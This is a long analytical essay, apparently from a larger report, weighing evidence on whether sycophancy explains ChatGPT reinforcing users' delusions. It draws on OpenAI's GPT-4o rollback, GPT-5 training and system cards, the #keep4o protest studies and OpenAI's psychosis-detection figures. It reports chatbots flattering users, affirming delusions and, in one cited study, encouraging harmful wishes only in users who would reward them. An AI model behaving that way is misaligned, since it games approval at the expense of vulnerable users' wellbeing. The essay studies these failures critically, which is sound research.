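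GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. Users complained of a sharp change in late April, so eWeek goes too far in tracing the whole problem to the March update, but its account is further evidence that OpenAI had not returned to a neutral model.

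The trouble may have started before GG. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Unless all of these emails arrived in the last five days of the month, some must have been about an earlier version. It could have been the January update, when OpenAI said it had made GPT-4o more enthusiastic with emoji, perhaps especially when the user used them first.

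In a later lawsuit against OpenAI, the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old who died, makes a much stronger claim about these updates. She alleges that OpenAI engineered them to detect users' emotions and mirror them, PPC Land reports. According to IBTimes UK, she also argues that the sycophancy OpenAI admitted in April was present, in a more acute form, throughout the months when Carrier used ChatGPT. These are one side's allegations, and the note about emoji is weak support for them. Internal training records would be far better evidence, and the litigation may eventually reveal some. In February 2026, a number of similar cases became part of a single coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to the Tech Justice Law Project.

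OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives some idea of how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. It reports a sycophancy score for the latest GPT-4o nearly three times that of the model replacing it. The release notes list no new GPT-4o model between the rollback and August, only a change to its instructions for generating images. The score therefore probably describes GG, the version users went back to in April.

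### A large dose and a moderate one

The rollback replaced a very sycophantic chatbot with a moderately sycophantic one, so comparing the two doesn't show how users would have fared with a chatbot that wasn't sycophantic. If users did equally badly with both, sycophancy might be harmless, or the moderate level might already be enough to do the damage. The second possibility is a serious one because, in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even slight sycophancy made catastrophic spirals more common.

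OpenAI says it also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o model that stayed in use, which is another flaw in the comparison. ChatGPT may therefore have been somewhat less flattering in May than in early April, even if the underlying model was the same. The difference was probably small, since OpenAI notes that prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

There is little public evidence of how the restored version behaved that spring. After the rollback, Anna Stewart, a reporter for CNN (2025), asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It first suggested that she might be one in a metaphorical sense, then said that no evidence supported the literal claim. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was blunter, telling her "Nah, you're not a god", though it also added a qualification. ChatGPT's answer was acceptable, if a little flattering, but one question from a reporter can't show how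 it would have responded to a user who had believed for weeks that he was a god.

The sycophancy account predicts that delusional spirals would keep starting in May at roughly the same rate as in early April. Cases that began after the rollback, such as Allan Brooks's, are therefore not evidence against it, but they are only weak evidence for it, because the role-play completion account also predicts them. The episode is more informative about training. Many of the notorious answers were replies to a single silly message, with no long story for the chatbot to continue, so role-play explains them poorly. A change in reward explains them better, and OpenAI itself favoured that explanation.

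The company documents contain no measurement of how the two versions handled delusions. If OpenAI has kept both HH and GG, it could still give them the same delusional conversations and count how often each treats the belief as true or adds to it. It could also test GPT-4o versions from before 2025 to see whether the rate rose along with the flattery.

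## Company documents: what GPT-5 changed in August and October 2025

Unlike the April update, GPT-5 came with published sycophancy scores, so outsiders can check whether training changed its behaviour. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model twice within two months, with different aims. In August it tried to make the model less sycophantic with all users. In October it trained the model to respond to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The August change is the more direct test of whether sycophancy explains why chatbots reinforce delusions.

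### Training against agreement

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on conversations typical of ChatGPT's traffic, scoring the model's answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the training also used examples that would normally lead to over-agreement to teach the model not to over-agree. For the sycophancy account, the important change is that the reward itself now discouraged agreement, whereas OpenAI's first remedy in April had been a new system prompt.

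OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of messages that might draw a sycophantic reply. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 model that reasons before answering 0.040. (One sentence in the system card swaps the first two scores, but its table and the launch post agree that GPT-4o did worse.) The launch post describes this as a fall from 14.5% sycophantic replies to less than 6%. OpenAI also tried GPT-5 on some real users and graded a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users.

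Both measurements show a drop of roughly two thirds, so the training very probably reduced sycophancy, though it is less clear how broadly. OpenAI called the figures from real users preliminary, and its discussion of sycophancy in the system card includes neither the test messages nor the scoring rule. OpenAI also did not say whether the same scorer supplied the training reward and graded the tests. If so, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid whatever that scorer detects, which is more likely to be gushing praise than quiet acceptance of a user's view of the world.

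Delusional conversations also have little effect on the figures from real users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 replies would include about one reply to such a message. Average sycophancy could therefore fall by 69% even if those conversations did not improve.

Suppose, though, that sycophancy fell there as much as it did on the fixed set of messages. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the tipping point for a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time is 60% confidence in the false claim. Reducing the sycophancy rate in proportion to GPT-5's score, from 50% to about 18%, raises the tipping point to about 96%. Most people who still had real doubts would then be fairly safe, and new delusional spirals should have become much rarer after August. If they did not, it would be hard to defend the sycophancy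 account by arguing that the reduction was too small.

They could argue that it missed the kind of sycophancy that matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in five model families. Every base model, trained only to continue text, already deferred to claims in the prompt. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model after post-training. A delusional user often supplies the false claim, so deference to the prompt may be more relevant than giving in to objections, and it does not come from rewards for agreement.

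*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that a new reward would remove every kind of sycophancy. In most of the models it covers, acceptance of the user's framing was high from the start and changed little during training. Other kinds generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on how models come to give in when users object, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* found to be common in base models too. Neither study can establish what happened inside GPT-5, because only OpenAI can inspect its training stages.

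OpenAI also found that the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% smaller with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. Random falsehoods alone caused some spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, so an improvement after August might be partly due to GPT-5 making up fewer facts.

### Break reminders and a warmer tone

On 4 August, three days before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In April, it had diagnosed a different problem, that the model agreed too readily, which calls for a change to the reward used in training. The October training followed from the August diagnosis, since a model that misses signs of delusion needs to be trained to recognise them.

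That work was unfinished when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had consulted more than 90 physicians on how to evaluate complex conversations, but in the system card it described emotional dependency and mental distress as areas it was still researching. As far as OpenAI's documents show, the August version of GPT-5 had substantial training against sycophancy and no comparable training on delusions, which makes it close to the model needed to test whether sycophancy is why chatbots reinforce delusions.

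On 4 August, ChatGPT also began to show reminders during long sessions, asking whether it was a good time for a break. Delusional spirals tend to happen in long sessions, so a comparison of July with September would mix the effect of the reminders with that of the new model. The reminders probably had only a modest effect, since users could dismiss them by clicking "Keep chatting".

After users protested about GPT-5, Altman promised more control over warmth and emoji, while acknowledging that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions in a small percentage of users, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures.

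There was some reason to want figures, since *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Oxford Internet Institute research in which training language models for warmth made them less reliable. The change also complicates later comparisons, because the sycophancy scores date from 7 August, while the version OpenAI used as its October baseline dates from 15 August and may already have had the warmer tone.

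### What the October training contained

For the October update, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts, analysed or rated the models' answers, or gave general advice. OpenAI also compiled detailed guides describing sensitive conversations and which answers are good or bad. It used them to train the model and track its performance.

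In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user writes, after "many earlier messages", that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts, offers exercises to calm the panic, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. It also reassures the user that they aren't crazy for feeling targeted, and says the feeling means, among other things, "You’re paying very close attention." The model contradicts the delusion and compliments the user in the same reply.

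On 27 October, more than three weeks after deploying the new model, OpenAI amended its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added that the model should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. OpenAI summarised the new guidance as avoiding affirmation of "ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress". The reference to distress could matter a good deal, because a man who is delighted to believe he has made a world-changing discovery may show none, and a model that looks for distress could miss him.

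OpenAI also changed which model handled sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress. It had been sending them to reasoning models, but after the October update it judged GPT-5 Instant, the faster default model, to be just as good at handling them and sent them there instead. This applied to users who had selected any non-reasoning model, which would include GPT-4o.

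A subscriber who had gone back to GPT-4o could therefore get an answer from the October version of GPT-5 when most distressed. If harm declined among GPT-4o's remaining users that autumn, this routing might explain it. If a chat log records only the model the user selected, some answers labeled GPT-4o could also have come from GPT-5.

### Why October is a weak test

According to the sycophancy account, a chatbot's general habit of agreeing with users carries over into conversations about delusions. In August, OpenAI weakened that general habit, so if the model also responded better to delusions, that would be evidence that the two are connected. In October, OpenAI trained the model directly on delusional conversations. Better responses to delusions would then be expected whether the original problem came from sycophancy, role-play or something else.

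In the reweighting formula, the reward can differ from one prompt to another, so a model could learn to agree with fewer delusions without becoming less agreeable elsewhere. Suppose a model agrees with 30 out of 100 bad business plans and 30 out of 100 delusions. If correcting the user adds three points to the reward only when the user seems unwell, and β is 1, agreement with delusions falls to about 2 in 100, while agreement with bad business plans stays at 30 in 100.

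Training rarely separates behaviours so neatly, since what a model learns from one kind of prompt also affects its responses to others. But a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently. Williams and colleagues' model encouraged harmful wishes only in the few users who would reward it. The October version of GPT-5 could have learned a benign form of this, being firm with people who seem ill and agreeable with everyone else.

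OpenAI's documents do not show whether this happened. In its addendum to the system card, OpenAI compared the August and October versions on 13 categories of disallowed content, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, image inputs and factual recall. The comparison did not include a sycophancy test, although OpenAI had used one in August.

The published results suggest that the update affected more than mental health. Scores rose in ten of the eleven categories OpenAI was already testing, including sexual exploitation, where the share of acceptable answers rose from 78.5% to 91%. Either OpenAI had also changed other parts of the training, or training on distress had affected the model's answers on other subjects. Accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. Everyday sycophancy could have risen or fallen.

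One result in the addendum fits poorly with the sycophancy account. The August version of GPT-5 was already much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, yet it gave acceptable answers in only 27% of the new mental-health test, compared with 93% for the October version. However, OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low score for the August version was likely.

A better experiment would give both versions a hopeless business plan and a grandiose theory from a cheerful user who shows no sign of illness. If October GPT-5 still praised the plan but challenged the theory, the update would have changed how it responds to delusions specifically. If it was more critical of both, the October update would amount to a stronger version of the August one and be more useful as evidence.

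### Tone since October 2025

OpenAI did make ChatGPT warmer again, within six weeks of the October update. It has since adjusted the tone in both directions.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer and more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
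| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You’ll never believe…" |
| May 2026 | New default Instant model | Greater use of past chats, files and connected email |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6, mainly for free users | Shorter and less flattering answers |

Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted GPT-5.1 to make ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to". The next day, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI repeated the tests it had introduced in October and found safety comparable to GPT-5's. The results are reassuring about conversations with obvious signs of distress, but the tests do not measure everyday flattery.

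Some later changes are relevant to the rival explanations. The teasers that OpenAI reduced in March 2026 resemble the cliffhangers in Allan Brooks's conversation, so reducing them would help if they kept people in delusional spirals. The May model, described in Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), may have had the opposite effect. It drew on more of a user's past chats, so it could carry an old story into a new conversation even if its tone was restrained.

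In October 2026, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT, with Sol for paying users and the smaller Luna for free users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. Three weeks later, it updated Luna to be more concise and use less "overly flattering language" (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*). Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no comparative results for the flattery.

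OpenAI did publish other scores for the update, and some got worse. On MentalHealthBench, its test of how models handle mental-health situations, Luna's score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The drop is probably not due to chance, since the standard error for the new version was about 0.97. Factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. If the update did reduce flattery, answers about mental health got worse at the same time, whereas a simple version of the sycophancy account would suggest they should improve. But the benchmark covers more than delusions, and answers in OpenAI's general health test also became about 12% shorter, so the update may have removed useful advice as well as flattery.

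The update left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. This gives OpenAI a comparison it lacked in August 2025, when it moved free and paying users to GPT-5 together. It could track delusional conversations in both groups before and after 29 October 2026. Free and paying users differ in other ways and use different models, but a fall among free users alone would be hard to attribute to publicity or the season.

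## User behaviour: the backlash and who stayed on GPT-4o

Some people who received GPT-5 in August 2025 wanted GPT-4o back, although GPT-5 was less sycophantic, and those who paid for ChatGPT soon got it. Their protest is some evidence of what users reward. Their return to GPT-4o also makes the August switch to GPT-5 a weaker test of why chatbots reinforce delusions.

### Removal, return and retirement

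OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, and accounts lost GPT-4o as soon as they received the new model. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) quotes the release notes and points out that they allowed no transition period. Chats begun with GPT-4o would reopen in GPT-5. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that only Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using the older models, for 60 days.

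Complaints soon filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August, about a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. At first they had to turn on a setting to see it. On 12 August he announced that it was in the model menu by default for all paying users, and that they would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

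This menu was still available only to paying subscribers when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

That announcement came on 29 January 2026, 15 days before the retirement on 13 February. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred its style and warmth. By the time of the announcement, newer models let users adjust the chatbot's warmth, and most people had moved to GPT-5.2. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI officials gave a further reason in internal meetings, saying that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. If the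 report is right, OpenAI considered GPT-4o riskier than its successors, but not necessarily because of sycophancy.

OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it is unclear how many people that was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a service with more than 900 million weekly users, 0.1% of whom would be about 900,000. OpenAI also probably counted free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If so, the percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could. For instance, if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

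### What the protesters wrote

Researchers have analysed the protest in three collections of posts, mostly from X, where users posted under the hashtag #keep4o. The percentages below are shares of all the posts each researcher classified.

| Study | Posts | Attachment to GPT-4o | Work, tools or quality | Choice or rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English, 6–14 August 2025 | 27% | 13% "instrumental dependency"; 3.7% productivity | 5% explicit loss of choice; about 16% language of rights |
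| Wu | 57,419 in 38 languages, August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% | 11% no equivalent replacement; 5% personalised support | 12% |
| Naito, Japanese | 74, 8–9 August 2025 | 78% | 1% | 1% |
| Naito, English | 76, 8–9 August 2025 | 38% | 7% | 8% |

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. They found attachment in 402 posts and instrumental dependency (reliance on GPT-4o as a tool) in 192, with 93 posts containing both.

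The second figure probably overstates how many people missed GPT-4o as a tool. Only 55 posts were about productivity, while 143 expressed a feeling of being respected, validated or understood. Judging by the counts, Lai classed most of those 143 as instrumental dependency, but people who miss being validated may be missing the sycophancy itself.

Lai measured complaints about choice separately by searching for set words and phrases. This missed many relevant posts, so those figures are minimums. The sample also depends heavily on a few people, since ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

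Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected far more posts and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Only 40% gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% gave trust and emotional continuity as a reason, 31% the model's style and the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could have two reasons, so these percentages total more than 100.

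A person who reclassified 200 of the posts agreed only moderately with the language models on some of these categories, including emotional continuity and users' rights, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But a few misclassified posts are unlikely to change the finding that no single motive dominated.

The smallest study, Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), found attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) but only 29 of 76 English ones (38%). Naito suggests this is because Japanese users more often describe themselves through their relationships, but he didn't measure this, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

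Naito also gave each post only one label, choosing the more emotional one when a post was ambiguous. One Japanese user wrote about crying all morning over a lost friend, then asked OpenAI to let users choose the earlier model again. Naito counted this as attachment, so the demand for choice doesn't appear in his totals. He labelled only six of his 150 posts as performance comparisons, but this method could have missed comparisons in other posts.

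### Attachment or control

The protest can be read as evidence that users reward the behaviour that harms some of them. Attachment was more common than complaints about lost tools in all three studies, and many users praised GPT-4o's manner. In Wu's collection, 5,746 posts opposed measures that changed how the model behaved, including safety mechanisms and the routing of sensitive conversations to other models. Some protesters were therefore asking OpenAI to end measures meant partly to protect people in distress.

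OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. User approval therefore influenced the chatbot's behaviour through this feedback as well as through training and A/B tests.

However, users could be attached to GPT-4o without wanting flattery. They also valued its steadiness, its humour or the history they had built up with it, and a model could keep much of that while contradicting them when they were wrong. ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, confirmed in September 2025 that routing could change the model in the middle of a chat about "sensitive and emotional topics". A grieving user with no delusions might well resent that, so objections to routing don't show that someone wanted their delusions confirmed.

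The other reading of the backlash is that people mostly wanted control, a working tool and good answers. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without warning, and Altman conceded that it was a mistake to do this to people who relied on older models for work. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also said that the system for choosing between GPT-5's models had broken for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A user who complained that day about poor answers may have been describing a fault that OpenAI soon fixed.

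Wu found the most posts around the retirement in February 2026. By then OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and spent months adjusting the tone of its newer models, so neither the fault nor the surprise can explain the whole protest. But the hashtag already had an organised following, so more posts need not mean stronger feelings.

The two motives are also hard to separate within a single post. One user in Lai's sample wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." This is a demand for choice, but "who" also suggests attachment.

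Counting more posts would not show which motive was more common among ChatGPT's users. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 of the about 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. People who were glad to lose the flattery had no reason to use the hashtag. Protesters may have exaggerated their grief for an audience, or played it down because others mocked it. Of the posts that made a demand, 13% objected to stigma. The posts do show that both motives existed, and that the people who wanted GPT-4o back were not typical users.

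### Who was left on GPT-4o

Before August, GPT-4o was the default model, and Willison notes that many people never switched away from it. Its users in July were therefore close to a cross-section of everyone who used ChatGPT. By September, its users were people who paid for a subscription and picked the old model from a menu. They differed from GPT-5's users before either model could have had any effect.

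Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 paying users are in a delusional spiral when GPT-5 arrives, and that the two models affect them identically. If 20% of those 100 people return to GPT-4o, but only 2% of the others do, GPT-4o ends up with 218 users, 20 of whom are in a spiral. That is 9%, eleven times the 0.8% rate on GPT-5, even though the models have the same effect.

Self-selection could also have the opposite effect and make GPT-4o look safer than it was, if enough of the people who went back to it were at less risk than the average user. A novelist who wanted help with plots, for example, may have been at less risk.

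The group still using GPT-4o probably kept changing after August. The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* describes a December 2025 survey of people recruited through #keep4o and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Among the GPT-4o users who had left ChatGPT, 97% gave routing as a reason. This sample can't show how many people left, but it suggests that those most bothered by the routing were among the first to leave. If they were also the most vulnerable, their departure alone would lower the rate of harm on GPT-4o.

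### Free and paying users

A fairer comparison would group people by the plan they had on 6 August 2025, the day before GPT-5 launched, rather than by the model they chose. OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5, and they could return to GPT-4o only by subscribing, while paying users could return to it until February 2026. If GPT-4o was worse for people in a delusional spiral, harm should have fallen more among free users than among paying ones. The groups need to be based on plans from before the launch because some free users may have subscribed to get GPT-4o back.

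The expected difference between free and paying users is small. The same 10,000 paying users can be compared with 10,000 free users, of whom 100 are also in a spiral. If GPT-5 instead ends half of the spirals and GPT-4o ends none, 50 free users remain in a spiral. Among paying users, 40 of the 80 who stayed with GPT-5 remain in one, as do all 20 who went back to GPT-4o, for a total of 60. The two groups differ by only 10 people in 10,000, even though GPT-5 halved the number of spirals among those who used it.

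OpenAI has enough users to detect a difference of that size, but outsiders would need its records to look for it. Comparing how much each group changed would remove any constant differences between free and paying users, but not the effect of, say, a new feature for subscribers that autumn.

The clearest contrast also lasted only a few weeks, from 12 August until OpenAI announced its routing of sensitive conversations on 2 September. That is long enough for a delusional spiral like Allan Brooks's, but probably too short for most of the resulting harm to appear in records.

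The switch on 7 August also made it possible to separate sycophancy from role-play by comparing new chats with continuing ones. Many free users had unfinished GPT-4o chats that reopened in GPT-5, and they could raise the same belief in a new chat, though ChatGPT's memory would make the difference between the two less clear.

In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o for its remaining users, so losing access did not depend on whether they chose to leave. But by then many of their most sensitive messages were probably already going to GPT-5 models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were building their own versions through the API. The removal might therefore have changed little, even if GPT-4o had been harmful.

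On 17 February, according to Wu, OpenAI removed the API model that tracked ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. The newest dated version still available was from November 2024, so outside researchers can no longer use the API to test the later version that people had fought to keep.

### Who used which model

| Dates | Model in ChatGPT | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to 24 April 2025 | GPT-4o, probably the March version (GG) | Free and paying users, by default |
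| 24–29 April 2025 | GPT-4o, April update (HH) | Free and paying users, for less than five days in most cases |
| 29 April to 7 August 2025 | Restored GPT-4o, probably GG | Free and paying users, by default |
| 7 August to 3 October 2025 | GPT-5, including the August version | All free users and most paying users, as the rollout reached them; Enterprise and Edu customers could keep older models for 60 days |
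| 8–12 August 2025 to 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o, probably still GG | Paying users who chose it; from September, other models could answer their sensitive messages |
| 3 October to November 2025 | October GPT-5 | Free and paying users, by default; also GPT-4o's users in sensitive parts of a chat |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2 from December | Most users |
| 13 February to 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o, only inside custom GPTs (chatbots that customers had configured) | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers |
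| After 3 April 2026 | No GPT-4o for text chats | Nobody in ChatGPT; developers could still reach older versions through the API |

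## Company measurements of psychosis-related conversations

Only OpenAI can search all of ChatGPT's conversations for signs of delusion. On 27 October 2025, it estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In the same post, OpenAI reported that October GPT-5 gave far fewer bad answers in mental-health conversations than August GPT-5. News coverage sometimes conflated this finding about the chatbot with the estimate about its users. Neither compares August GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the comparison most needed to test the sycophancy account.

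### How many people is 0.07%?

Irina Raicu, an Internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, points out that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, 0.07% of them would be about 560,000 people a week.

That is a lot of people, but it is a smaller share than the share of people who have these illnesses. Rough worldwide estimates are about 0.3% for schizophrenia and about 0.5% for bipolar disorder, which involves episodes of mania. Those estimates count people who have an illness, while OpenAI counted people whose messages showed signs of one in a particular week. Many people with bipolar disorder are well in any given week, and many who are unwell would not tell a chatbot. If 0.5% of users had such an illness and one in seven of them wrote something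 revealing that week, OpenAI would have found 0.07% even if ChatGPT had made nobody ill.

The low share also doesn't mean that ChatGPT is harmless. If it had caused 10,000 of the 560,000 cases and a better model ended all of them, the share of users showing signs would fall only from 0.07% to just under 0.069%. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly change the numbers, so a fall that small would be impossible to detect.

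The estimate may also leave out people with isolated delusions, perhaps including Allan Brooks.

### False alarms

OpenAI compares detecting psychosis-related conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To catch a useful share of real cases, it had to accept some false alarms. It did not publish how many of its flags were wrong or how many cases it missed.

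As a hypothetical example, suppose that 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's detector finds 70% of them (its recall) and correctly ignores 99.95% of everyone else (its specificity). Out of a million users, 300 show signs, and the detector finds 210 of them. It also flags 0.05% of the other 999,700, which is about 500 people. It therefore flags about 710 users, or 0.07%, and about seven in ten of those flags are wrong.

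The true rate could also be much higher than 0.07%. If 0.2% of users showed signs, and a more cautious detector flagged 30% of them and 0.01% of everyone else, it would flag 600 real cases and about 100 false ones per million users, which is also 0.07%.

False alarms would also hide a change over time. In the first example, halving the number of real cases would reduce the flagged share by only 15%, because the 500 false alarms would remain. Raising the detector's specificity to 99.97% would reduce that share by 28%, even if the users did not change.

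OpenAI gave no estimate from before August 2025, so the 0.07% figure cannot show whether fewer users had delusions after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The mental-health sections of its later system cards report how models respond rather than how many users show signs of psychosis. A new estimate would not be enough to establish a trend, because OpenAI expects to keep changing its methods and says future measurements may not be comparable. To measure a trend, OpenAI would need to run one unchanged detector over conversations from several months, such as March, July, September and November 2025, and have clinicians check a sample of the flagged conversations from each month.

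### Better answers to the same users

OpenAI also estimated that the October update led to a 65% reduction in the rate of answers that fell short of its standard in challenging mental-health conversations in live traffic. This rate measures ChatGPT's answers, so it could fall without any change in the number of users showing signs of psychosis. For example, if 10,000 messages a week call for a careful answer and the share of bad answers drops from 20% to 7%, ChatGPT gives 700 bad answers a week instead of 2,000, but users still send the same 10,000 messages.

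OpenAI did not report the rate of bad answers before the update, so the 65% reduction doesn't show how many people were spared one. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% would both be 65% reductions, but the second would spare far fewer people.

The 65% figure is still the post's best evidence that ChatGPT's answers improved, because it comes from real conversations. But it compares the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, so it is weak evidence about whether the earlier reduction in sycophancy helped.

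### The test that August GPT-5 failed

OpenAI automatically graded GPT-5's answers on a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The August version gave an acceptable answer in 27% of them and the October version in 92%. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test do not represent ordinary traffic, but *ChatGPT*, from the German news site heise online, presents the 27% as the share of real conversations about psychosis or mania that GPT-5 handled as OpenAI wanted.

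OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two equally good models each fail a different, random 10% of conversations. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model would score close to zero and the second about 90%. This effect could partly explain August GPT-5's low score, depending on how many of the cases came from its own failures.

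Selection probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because answers also improved in live traffic. But it may help explain why the share of unacceptable answers fell more on the test (about 90%) than in live traffic (65%).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the difficult conversations in the company's tests are typically very long and contain bad answers from past models in their earlier turns. August GPT-5 therefore often had to change course after an earlier model had already responded badly, perhaps by accepting the delusion. The role-play completion account predicts that this would be hard even for a model that rarely flattered users in new chats.

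Another result in the same document fits the sycophancy account a little better. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before answering, scored 47% on the mental-health test, compared with 25% for August GPT-5 in the same round of testing. It had also been less sycophantic than the main GPT-5 model in OpenAI's August tests. But that difference was very small, and reasoning may have helped in other ways, for instance by letting the model notice that the user was unwell.

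OpenAI also did not publish a breakdown of the failures. A failure could mean that the model agreed that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts, or that it corrected the belief but gave other unsuitable advice. Willison complains of "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests cover.

Even so, the result counts against a strong version of the sycophancy account, because making the chatbot less sycophantic in general was not enough to make it respond well in long conversations that had already gone wrong. Reducing sycophancy may still have helped, since GPT-4o might have done even worse.

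### The missing score for GPT-4o

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's score on this test. If GPT-4o had scored 5%, August GPT-5's 27% would have been an improvement, as the sycophancy account predicts. If GPT-4o had scored about 27%, that would have suggested that less sycophancy made no difference in these conversations. If GPT-4o had scored 50%, August GPT-5 would have been worse at handling delusions despite being less sycophantic.

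Even this comparison would favor one model if the test conversations came mostly from the other's failures. A test built mostly from GPT-4o's failures, for example, would make August GPT-5 look better than it was. A fair test would choose conversations without looking at how either model had answered.

OpenAI did compare October GPT-5 with GPT-4o by having psychiatrists and psychologists rate 677 answers from difficult mental-health conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired answers from October GPT-5. OpenAI also used GPT-4o for comparison in similar ratings of answers about suicide and self-harm, and heise online found it unclear why, since OpenAI had used the earlier GPT-5 elsewhere.

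Nothing OpenAI published in October rules out that August GPT-5 handled delusions as badly as GPT-4o, or worse. In clinicians' ratings of answers from selected conversations, October GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. In live traffic, it gave 65% fewer than August GPT-5. These percentages can't validly be combined because they come from different sets of conversations. If they could, then for every 100 undesired answers from GPT-4o, October GPT-5 would have given 61 and August GPT-5 about 174.

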